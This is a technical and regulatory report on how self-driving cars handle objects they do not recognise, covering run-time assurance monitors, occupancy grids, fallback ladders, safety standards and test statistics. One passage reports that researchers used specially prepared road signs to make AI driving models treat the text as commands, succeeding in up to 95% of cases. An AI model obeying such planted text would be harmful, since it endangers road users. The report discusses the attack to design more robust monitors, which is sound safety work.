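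In experiments by Kumar and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, increasing motion blur reduced the share of prediction sets containing the true label from 92.3% to 77.2%. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes that stands in for lidar, the share stayed above 84.5%, which could still be below the 90% target. Recalibrating on foggy or blurred examples can restore the guarantee for those conditions, as long as the car can detect which conditions it is in.

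Abstention partly makes up for this, because the software abstains more often as conditions worsen. On ModelNet40, it abstained on about 14% of inputs under mild disturbance and up to 46% in heavy rain. On ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in a thousand classes, it abstained on about half under mild disturbance and up to 63% in rain. A car that cannot identify half the objects it detects needs a way to drive without identifying them.

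The guarantee does not cover unknown objects. The true label of a kangaroo is not on the list of classes, so no set can contain it. A kangaroo with a softmax output of 94.6% for "pedestrian" would produce a set containing only "pedestrian", which looks like certainty. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If one object in 10,000 is unknown and the software gets every unknown object wrong, coverage falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues tested only distorted versions of known classes, so their results do not show how often the second threshold would flag a kangaroo.

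### Reflective clothing on a test track

Production cars can fail on familiar objects too, without any simulated fault. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a test of automatic braking for pedestrians at night. Its researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in plain black, black with reflective strips, or a reflective jacket.

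The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. Reflective clothing, which helps human drivers notice a pedestrian, made the Honda and the Mazda less likely to slow down.

Every such system includes pedestrians among its classes, so the dummy was a known object with an unfamiliar appearance. The bright strips may have broken up the outline that the software uses to detect people, or dazzled the camera, but the test did not establish the cause. Three models are too few to rank manufacturers, but the test shows that a good result with a dummy in ordinary clothes does not carry over to road workers and police officers, who wear reflective clothing because they work near traffic.

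## Designs that check for obstacles without naming them

The OOD scores in those experiments are meant to show when a neural network's answer is unreliable. Other designs add a much simpler program that checks only whether something solid is in the way, because the network will sometimes be wrong. The network still drives the car, but the simpler program can limit the car's speed or apply the brakes. Because this program does so little, engineers can verify it thoroughly.

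### From Simplex to a standard for aircraft

Sorting a list of numbers illustrates the principle. A fast, complicated sorting program may contain bugs, but a short program can check that its output is in order and contains the original numbers. If the check fails, the computer runs a slow program that engineers have proved correct. This combination always produces a correctly sorted list, even if the fast program is often wrong.

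In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the use of this idea in control systems to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, who called it the Simplex architecture. In 2001 Lui Sha described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller runs the system until a monitor finds that the system is approaching an unsafe state, and then a simple, proven controller takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

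The standards body ASTM published this approach as standard F3269 in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written mainly for drones. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe. The builder instead has to show that the parts around the function will contain its errors, and those parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets.

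The standard's most useful idea for unrecognised objects is coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that every condition in which the complex function will operate needs a monitor that can detect when that function misbehaves and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the builder must add it or rule out operating in that condition. The builder therefore cannot rely on the classifier having been accurate in tests.

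The standard also allows a system to have several monitors that trigger different recoveries, but the builder must rank them by priority so that the switch receives one unambiguous command. The brake module in Uber's test car had no such ranking for the two systems that could command it. Returning control also needs care, because a system that switches back as soon as the danger recedes may alternate between its two controllers, as the survey vessel did when it repeatedly turned away from the container and back.

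Perception is harder to check than sorting because no quick test can show that a car's list of objects is complete. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the problem manageable by checking only for solid obstacles that the car might hit.

### A map of occupied space

They begin by proving that avoiding obstacles does not require classifying them. Let O₁ to O_M be the areas that M obstacles occupy. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its destination without its position x ever entering any of them. Staying out of every area is the same as staying out of all of them combined:

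x ∉ O₁ and x ∉ O₂ and … and x ∉ O_M is equivalent to x ∉ (O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M)

The planner therefore needs only a map of occupied space, without boundaries between objects. Bansal and colleagues accept that classes help with prediction and smoother driving. The proof assumes that the occupied areas at each moment are known, but a moving object's future areas have to be predicted.

An occupancy grid is a common way to store such a map. The software divides the ground around the car into squares, perhaps 20 centimetres across, and estimates the probability that each is occupied. A square starts at 50% if nothing is known about it. Each sensor reading then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, as in the container example.

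Suppose a lidar return is four times as likely from an occupied square as from an empty one. One return raises the probability of occupancy from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A beam that passes through a square and hits something beyond it lowers the probability. Squares hidden behind a parked lorry get no readings and stay at 50%, so the planner can distinguish "empty" from "not yet seen", a distinction that a list of objects does not make.

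A flat grid can also wrongly mark a square as clear when a beam passes over a fallen tyre in it. A basic grid doesn't record velocity, so following a pedestrian requires a separate tracker. Tesla's occupancy network produces a similar map, but because it is trained, it can still fail on an object unlike those in its training data.

### Finding obstacles from the shape of the ground

Perception Simplex uses an existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, that involves no training. A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, which produces a column of points in each direction. The algorithm takes the lowest point as ground and works up the column, calculating the slope between neighbouring points:

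α = arctan(Δz / Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height and Δx the horizontal distance. On a flat road the slope stays close to zero. If it changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle. For example, if one laser hits the road and the next hits something 30 centimetres higher and a metre further away, the slope is 17° and the algorithm marks an obstacle, whether the object is a kangaroo, a chair or an overturned lorry.

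Because the method uses only geometry, Bansal and colleagues could work out which obstacles it is certain to detect. The laser beams spread apart with distance, so an object further away has to be taller to guarantee detection. With the 64-laser lidar on Waymo's data-collection cars, the minimum height was under 50 centimetres at every distance up to 75 metres.

The safety program compares the obstacles it detects with the driving software's list. If the list is missing an obstacle that the car could hit within the time the car needs to stop, the program applies the brakes.

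### What the proof covers

The program also limits the car's speed. A car that reacts in L seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared needs a distance D to stop from speed v:

D = vL + v² / (2a)

Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within D:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues prove that a car below this speed always avoids an obstacle that the driving software has missed, provided that:

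- the obstacle is stationary (or moving away)
- it is at least as tall as a minimum height, which a regulator would have to set
- it is wide enough for a beam to hit, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres
- it reflects the laser light, and no smoke, dust or fog gets in the way
- the lidar has at least one point on the road in front of it, which rules out anything within about 7 metres of a Waymo car's main lidar.

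An overturned lorry on a clear day meets these conditions, but a pedestrian crossing the road or a chain hanging between two lidar beams does not. The paper's rule of thumb for bad weather cuts the lidar's range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, which would leave no guarantee in dense fog. The rule is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that absorption by the air limits the range even on a clear day.

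The proof also covers only obstacles that are missing from the driving software's list. If the software detects a deer and plans to drive into it, the safety program withdraws its braking command, because hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into traffic and the program cannot compare the two risks. The safety program would therefore not have helped with the utility pole that Waymo's software detected and assigned a low damage score. Bansal and colleagues include the Tempe crash in a table of fatal failures to detect an obstacle, but Uber's software had detected Herzberg and discarded her track history, so a comparison of lists might have found nothing missing.

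### Test results

The researchers ran the obstacle check on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the check to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found that the check had detected 7,402 of these, and the researchers examined the other 163 by hand. They concluded that the check had missed none of the obstacles, because in 153 cases the human-drawn label was larger than the object or out of place, and in the other ten the check had split one vehicle into two boxes.

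The same vehicles appear in frame after frame, so the 7,565 obstacles are not independent. If they were, zero misses would put the true miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. The count also excludes cases where the check detected an obstacle on an empty road.

The researchers then tested the whole system in a driving simulator. They placed a stationary vehicle ahead of the car and deleted it from the driving software's output. They ran 2,400 simulations at speeds from 5 to 40 metres a second and distances from 10 to 100 metres. The calculated speed limit was 17.7 metres a second. Below it, the results exactly matched those of a car that braked immediately, so the only collisions were ones that no braking could have prevented. Above the limit, the safety program had more collisions than the car that braked immediately.

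The simulated lidar could reach 100 metres, but a speed limit of 17.7 metres a second implies that it was guaranteed to detect an obstacle 75 centimetres high only within about 21 metres. Its 32 lasers were spread over a much wider angle than the 64 on Waymo's cars, which left larger gaps between the beams. The calculation also assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the slowest measured times for the program's two stages add up to 48 milliseconds. Using that delay would lower the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres a second.

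### A version that brakes less

In the one fault-free comparison the paper shows, the safety program caused a little extra braking and hardly slowed the car. But in the group's next paper, *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) write that Perception Simplex can be so cautious that it substantially worsens driving even when the network has made no mistake.

They propose two changes. Before braking, the safety program gives the driving software the location of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. It also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are to choose its response, braking for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releasing the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignoring anything further away.

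Standards normally forbid a safety program from relying on a neural network's output. The authors argue that lane detection is acceptable because it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it, and a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway. They also calculate the added risk if both fail at once. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety program. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 40%:

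| Design | Chance of an unsafe plan if both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 55% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 28% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |

According to the paper, neither design's guarantee covers this double failure. But an overturned lorry can both hide the lane markings and confuse the obstacle detector, so the two may fail together when the car meets an object it does not recognise. In the tests, one network also produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. The new design's guarantee is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, though the design may still be worth having if it removes enough needless braking.

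### Deciding which source to believe

When one source reports an obstacle that another misses, Perception Simplex follows the more cautious source. There are other rules for resolving such disagreements, but any rule can fail if several sources share a blind spot.

With a majority vote, the car brakes if at least two of three detectors report an obstacle. If each misses 5% of obstacles independently, the vote misses 0.7%. Suppose that two of the detectors are camera networks trained on the same data, and both always miss a certain 1% of obstacles. The vote then misses 1.7%, because the two cameras outvote the lidar on those obstacles even when the lidar detects them.

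If the car instead follows the most cautious of the same three detectors, braking whenever any of them reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when all three do. That happens for only 0.06% of obstacles, even with the shared blind spot. However, this rule causes more false alarms. If each detector raises one at 1% of empty places, the car brakes at 3% of them, compared with 0.03% under a majority vote. Following the most cautious detector also requires one response that is clearly the safest, which a car usually has but a missile battery often does not.

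Weighting each source by its reliability is dangerous when reliability has been measured only on familiar objects, as in the floating container example. Weights that depend on current conditions can reduce the influence of a camera in glare, but they are much less useful against an unknown object that is clearly visible to every camera.

Satellite navigation has a stricter method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so four satellites are enough to give an answer but not to check it. A fifth lets the receiver check whether the signals are consistent. With a sixth, it can leave out each satellite in turn to find the faulty one. The receiver also calculates how large an undetected error could be, and warns the pilot if that exceeds a set limit.

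*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* proposes extending these checks to a car's sensors. Suppose the lidar and radar put a stopped lorry 40 metres away and the camera, which has a typical error of 3 metres, puts it at 52. The camera differs from the others by four times its usual error, so the software can leave its reading out. However, if two sensors are wrong in the same way, the check may reject the one that is right. The check also cannot detect an object that no sensor reports, because it has no readings to compare. A satellite receiver has a list of the satellites that should be overhead, but no such list exists for the objects on a road.

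One kind of software can compensate for another's failures, just as radar can compensate for a camera blinded by glare. A geometric check and a neural network that share one lidar will both fail in thick smoke, but they are unlikely to both fail on the same strange shape.

### A ladder of responses

When doubt remains, the car can slow down, leave more room, avoid difficult manoeuvres or ask a person for help. If none of that is enough, it can stop.

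Its speed should depend on its clear sight distance, which is how far ahead its sensors can confirm that the road is empty. On an occupancy grid, this distance ends at the first square in the car's path that is occupied or not yet seen. For a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the earlier formula gives:

| Clear sight distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
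| 5 m | 5 m/s (18 km/h) |
| 15 m | 10 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 40 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| 75 m | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |

(The 17.7 in the simulations came from harder braking over a shorter distance.) These speeds apply to stationary obstacles. On a narrow road where another vehicle may be approaching, both vehicles need room to stop, so each should use only half the distance.

Slowing down also reduces the room the car needs to leave beside an object that might move. An unclassified object that sets off from the kerb at speed u could move u × (L + v/a) before the car stops, where L is the delay before braking, v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. At a brisk walk of 1.7 metres a second, the object could move 4.3 metres if the car is travelling at 10 metres a second, and 2.6 metres if it is travelling at 5. A car that cannot leave that much room should slow down further.

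The next step is to restrict manoeuvres. A car with a doubtful view to one side can stay in its lane instead of overtaking, or choose a route that avoids a difficult left turn. This adds a few minutes to the trip but avoids situations where the missing information matters most.

A remote helper can identify an object that the software cannot, but should not be part of an emergency response. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 50 metres in the five seconds a helper might spend studying the picture. The car should therefore slow down or stop before it requests help.

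Staffing is another limit. If each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every five hours, about seven people are busy on average, so a team of ten might cope. But if fog makes all 1,000 cars need help at once, the same ten people need more than three hours to help them all. Waymo's staff faced such a rush during the power cut in San Francisco.

### Two systems on test tracks

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a stepped fallback of this kind for parcel vans. Their "dependability cage" monitors a zone ahead of the van that changes with the van's speed and steering. The van makes an emergency stop if the number of lidar points in the zone exceeds a threshold, whatever the object is, or if the camera picture is too blurred. A remote operator then chooses between full autonomy, limited autonomy with smaller safety distances, and driving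 the van remotely.

If a rubbish bin narrows the road, for example, the operator can switch the van to limited autonomy so it can squeeze past. The operator watches throughout and must approve the return to full autonomy. The researchers programmed these mode changes in a form that software can check exhaustively against the safety requirements. That check assumes negligible delay in the sensors and the radio link, and does not establish that the lidar will detect the bin.

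In practice, the van goes straight from full autonomy to an emergency stop, and a person then brings it back up through the levels of autonomy. The researchers plan to let future versions request limited autonomy without stopping first.

They tried the system on a model car and then on a full-sized vehicle in Brunswick, Germany, which they drove towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 metres a second. After some adjustment, the system detected the object and requested an emergency stop one metre before impact. If that distance is meant literally, the request came far too late. Even at 5 metres a second, a vehicle braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop, and at 20 it would hit the object almost at full speed. The test shows that the parts work together, but not that they prevent a collision. The system also detected a translucent bag over the camera. The paper gives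 no rates for missed obstacles or needless stops.

*Autonomous vehicles*, an article from heise online, describes the University of Magdeburg's AULA-KI project, which uses a six-seat shuttle with eight lidars and two cameras. The shuttle's software estimates how trustworthy its own sensor data are. In trials it reliably detected interference from fog, rain and snow, and it could partly correct for moderate rain or snow. In heavier weather the shuttle usually came to a controlled stop. Project leader Christoph Steup said that the system erred on the side of caution when in doubt. The article does not say how many stops were needless or how long the software takes to react.

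A vehicle needs both kinds of check because they respond to different problems. The Magdeburg shuttle monitors the quality of its data, so a clear view of a chair in the road would not trigger a stop. The cage would detect the chair, but in fog its lidar might return too few points from the chair or too many from the fog.

### Monitors that can describe a scene

Neither check would work well on the flooded road in San Antonio, where the danger was not a solid object. A vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, might do better. Engineers can give it the camera image and ask whether anything ahead looks dangerous, and it may recognise floodwater or smoke from a fire even if the driving software has no class for them.

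Such models are large and can be slow. If waiting for a model's answer raised the car's total reaction time from half a second to two seconds, its safe speed with 40 metres of clear sight would fall from 17.7 to 12.4 metres a second. A slow model is therefore better suited to choosing a step on the ladder than to emergency braking. Rare errors also matter, because a monitor that examines one picture a second and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 would do so 3.6 times an hour.

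The model may also treat text on signs as commands. heise online reports that researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University used specially prepared signs to mislead AI models for autonomous vehicles in this way, succeeding in up to 95% of cases. A monitor built on a similar model could have the same weakness, so it should be able to make the car more cautious but never to cancel a warning from the geometric check.

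### Needless stops and rear-end collisions

Critics can argue that cautious overrides exchange one kind of crash for another, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. Perception Simplex is vulnerable to this problem because it brakes for obstacles missing from the driving software's list, and an obstacle that does not exist will normally be missing too. Checking detections against the list therefore filters out hardly any false alarms. The only other filter is the test of whether the car could hit the supposed obstacle.

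Evidence from real roads is mixed. Aniculaesei and colleagues cite research suggesting that automated cars hesitate too long at junctions, which can lead to rear-end and sideswipe crashes. But they also cite a matched comparison by Abdel-Aty and Ding that found automated cars had a lower risk of both types of crash than human-driven cars. Neither result isolates the effect of a safety override.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how many needless hard stops might be acceptable. Suppose an override prevents one collision with an obstacle every million kilometres, and that such a collision is 20 times as bad as a rear-end crash. If one needless stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash, the override does more good than harm as long as it makes fewer than one needless stop every 50 kilometres. If one in 100 does, the limit is one every 500 kilometres. Passengers would probably give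 up on a car that braked hard for nothing every 50 kilometres, whatever its effect on crashes.

Driving a little more slowly can also make the car's mistakes milder. With 40 metres of clear sight, reducing its top speed from 17.7 to 14.1 metres a second would let it stop for any stationary obstacle by braking at 3 metres per second squared instead of 5. This braking is slightly gentler than the typical false braking in the Tesla complaints, for which NHTSA identified no collisions.

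## What safety standards and regulators ask for

A maker that adds a safety program to its car must still decide how many missed obstacles and needless stops are acceptable. Voluntary standards describe how to reach and defend that decision. Regulators then review the maker's evidence, though in the United States they mostly act after something has gone wrong. Very few of the standards and regulations contain a number that a car has to meet.

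### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with road vehicles that work as designed but not well enough. It covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in what the sensors and software can do (ISO, 2022). Its examples of causes include incorrect perception of the surroundings and the rules of thumb that software uses to fuse sensor data.

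A triggering condition is the feature of a situation that exposes such a weakness. For the automated car on the country road, the kangaroo is the triggering condition, the classifier's lack of an animal class is the insufficiency, and driving on at full speed is the hazardous behaviour. The kangaroo would not be a triggering condition for a car that brakes for any solid object.

The standard sorts situations into four areas:

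| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crossing, tested many times | Area 4: an inflatable flamingo that nobody tested, but that the car would brake for |
| Hazardous | Area 2: fog that hides stopped cars from the lidar | Area 3: a kangaroo, before anyone has tried one |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. When a test car fails to brake for a kangaroo, kangaroos move from area 3 to area 2. The engineers can then change the software, restrict where the car drives or hand control to someone else. If new tests go well, kangaroos move to area 1. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report by the automotive standards association ASAM, describes the goal as a car that behaves safely in known situations and has a sufficiently low chance of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones.

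Simulation can speed up the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns triggering conditions, such as clutter or a narrow passage, into simulated layouts and flags an area 3 scenario whenever the navigation software breaks a safety limit. But the conditions come from a list that people wrote, so this method is probably better at finding unsafe combinations of familiar things than objects nobody anticipated.

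### How an unrecognised object falls between two standards

ISO 26262, the older standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions, such as a lidar that loses power or software that departs from its specification, and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262, so in theory the two standards complement each other, and an unrecognised object clearly belongs under ISO 21448.

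Teams working to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can both miss the risk from objects the system does not recognise. Suppose a supplier delivers a classifier for 20 classes, and kangaroos are not among them. The ISO 26262 team finds no fault because the classifier meets its specification. The ISO 21448 team starts from a list of triggering conditions. If nobody has put kangaroos on that list, the only remaining protection is the evidence about unknown situations, which is the hardest kind to collect. The car's self-diagnosis is unlikely to help, as in the Tempe crash.

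The boundary between a functional insufficiency and a systematic fault is also a matter of interpretation. ISO concedes that the first could be called a type of the second, but says that it needs different remedies. A dirty lens could reasonably appear in either analysis, and so could two subsystems that issue contradictory alerts. A company should make one person responsible for the cases that each team could leave to the other.

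A fallback can have the same kind of weakness as the function it replaces. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven vehicles that brake suddenly when they lose their connection, which may cause a rear-end collision. It argues that a fallback that cannot handle foreseeable situations safely can count as an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448. By that reasoning, Cruise's pull-over, which the software carried out as programmed, could also count as one.

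### Safety cases

Three newer documents add to this pair, and all of them rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, one claim might be that the car stops for any solid object over 30 centimetres high, and the evidence might be track tests and a proof about the spacing of lidar beams.

UL 4600, which Koopman did much to write, was first published in 2020. It requires developers to justify the set of object types that their perception software uses and to consider what happens when the software meets an object outside that set. If they rely on two sensors to compensate for each other's failures, they must also argue that the two won't fail together. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that would show if a claim in the safety case were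 false.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. For unknown objects, its most relevant part covers the training and test data, including whether they represent the conditions in which the car will drive. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of the whole automated vehicle, including its fallback. Disagreements between subsystems are easier to find by testing the whole vehicle than by testing each part alone.

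None of the three specifies which subsystem should take priority when they disagree, so the designer chooses a rule and defends it in the safety case. The ASTM standard for run-time assurance, by contrast, at least requires a ranking.

### What counts as a safe stop

SAE J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation, describes the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition. A user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that slows down in fog but keeps driving is operating at reduced performance and is not in a minimal risk condition.

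J3016 defines terms, so it does not specify where a car should stop. BSI's glossary entry *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. ISO 23793-1 (2024) classifies these manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

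### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The two texts have different legal effects. Countries that signed a 1998 agreement are expected to start bringing the Global Technical Regulation into national law, but can decline if they explain why. UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, lets countries recognise each other's approvals. A notice dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

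The draft UN regulation on automated driving uses a competent and careful human driver as its general benchmark, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Its fallback rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, if the person is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". The UN uses this term for much the same thing as SAE's minimal risk condition. SAE argues in its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that both types of system must aim to stop in a safe location.

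SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on what makers must report, notes that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches its stopped state in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way there. Makers would still have to report some of these events for other reasons, such as a serious crash. But engineers would also want to know about near misses during a pull-over, which can warn them of a problem before someone gets hurt.

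UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) includes meeting records in which an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts noted that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the issue again. A threshold based on size or mass would distinguish large animals such as kangaroos from insects, and no one would have to decide which animals are road users.

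### The European Union

The European Commission's binding *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to detect and respond to obstacles, including debris and lost cargo. It also treats missed and false detections as hazards that can occur without any system fault.

A vehicle that reaches the edge of its operational design domain, or that can no longer drive because of a failure, must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must stop in the safest possible place and aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. At that rate, stopping takes 24 metres from 50 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. A sudden obstacle calls for emergency braking, which can exceed that rate. The vehicle may move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone.

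The vehicle must be able to recognise certain conditions as limits of its domain, including rain, fog, light and road markings. An unfamiliar object is not among them, so it would not by itself trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and then perform such a manoeuvre, and the text does not require it to check for people underneath first. The text gives the protection of human life the highest priority, but a designer could still read the crash rule as permitting a pull-over like Cruise's.

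These rules apply to a limited market because the EU allows at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with automated valet parking.

### The United States

As of late 2026, there is no US federal standard for how an automated driving system must perform, including how it must stop. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a rulemaking that began on 10 March 2026 to create one. The United States voted for the UN's global regulation, but that vote does not make it US law. NHTSA has withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

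For now, NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. It received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies after June 2025 had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. Those counts include driver-assistance systems. This approach can address objects that no rule anticipated, such as a pickup towed backwards, but only after a car has encountered one.

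Two proposed US bills would add federal safety requirements for automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case and define the minimal risk condition in federal law, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for automated trucks. Trucks would have to be able to reach a safe stop when they leave the conditions they can handle, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. A House committee advanced that bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

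Cars with human drivers will have to meet a US federal standard for automatic emergency braking, which tests braking for other vehicles and pedestrians. A car could pass every test and still fail to brake for something else, such as a kangaroo. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline for major makers from September 2029 to September 2031, because 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA also asks for data on false braking and proposes a check that the system can detect its own malfunctions.

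### A test plan

The standards leave the details to the maker, who can turn the guidance into a fairly specific plan. The example below is for a parcel van that travels at up to 15 metres a second and whose sensors reach 50 metres ahead. The limits are invented.

| Test | What the engineers do | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out objects | Put 300 different objects, none of them in the training data, in the van's path | No collisions |
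| Sensor faults | Repeat with each sensor switched off, dirty or misaligned | No collisions |
| Conflicting inputs | Show an obstacle to one subsystem and an empty road to another | One command to the brakes, with no switching back and forth |
| Response time | Time the van from the first sensor data containing the object to the start of braking | 1.8 seconds in every run |
| False alarms | Drive ordinary routes with exactly the same settings | Under one needless hard stop per 5,000 km |
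| Field monitoring | Record new objects, disagreements and unsafe stops | Restrict the fleet if rates exceed those predicted at release |

The engineers should judge the first test by what the van does, since a van that labels a sofa "unknown" and hits it has failed. Someone outside the development team should choose the objects and keep them secret. Once the engineers have fixed a failure involving a sofa, the sofa is a known object and no longer tests how the van handles unknown ones. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash had this limitation.

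Limits on sensor faults need to vary by situation. *When and How Severely* (2026), which added noise to the inputs of AI driving models, found that a single noise limit for all conditions was too strict in four of six scenarios. It also warns that two disturbances with the same average error can differ in how often they cause severe mistakes. Some sensor-fault tests should also include an object left out of the training data, because the published experiments tested failing sensors and unknown objects separately.

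To test how the system handles conflicting inputs, engineers can also replay recorded drives with the class labels scrambled and the positions unchanged. The van may drive less smoothly, but it should still avoid everything solid. A van that discards an object's motion history whenever its label changes would fail this test immediately.

Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the van needs 22.5 metres to stop. That leaves 27.5 metres in which to react, which sets the time limit at 1.8 seconds. The test has to measure reaction time from when the raw data arrives, because starting when the software reports an object leaves out the delay before that report, which matters most. The average reaction time is not good enough either, since a van that usually reacts in half a second but sometimes takes three seconds would have an average within the limit and still sometimes fail to stop in time.

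Makers should set the false-alarm limit before testing and measure the false-alarm rate on the same software version that passed the obstacle tests. Otherwise they can pass the obstacle tests with a sensitive setting and the false-alarm test with a less sensitive one.

ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate. The statistics behind that estimate have some severe limits.

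### What a clean record can prove

If a van fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be 1% after 300 trials without a collision. To show that the van makes fewer than one needless hard stop per 5,000 kilometres, the engineers need 15,000 kilometres without a needless hard stop. To show fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, a company needs 300 million miles without one, which is more than Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

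One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Engineers who fix the fault and want to claim 1% again need another 300 trials with new objects.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real driving and that the software stays the same. Independence is the easiest to get wrong. If engineers test ten objects 30 times each, and the van either always or never detects a given object, the 300 trials are only as informative as ten. The upper limit on the share of objects it misses is then 26%, not 1%. Strictly speaking, each software update also starts the count again. Makers can argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, but they must do so in the safety case.

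### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The rule of three says nothing about how often a car will meet a new type of object. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking codes in the Second World War. If a fleet has recorded N encounters, and N₁ types of object turned up exactly once, then

P(the next object is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

If 40 object types each appear only once in a record of a million encounters, the chance that the next object is of a type new to the fleet is 4 in 100,000. If one encounter were removed at random from the record, its object would be new to the fleet only if it belonged to one of those 40 types, which would happen 40 times in a million.

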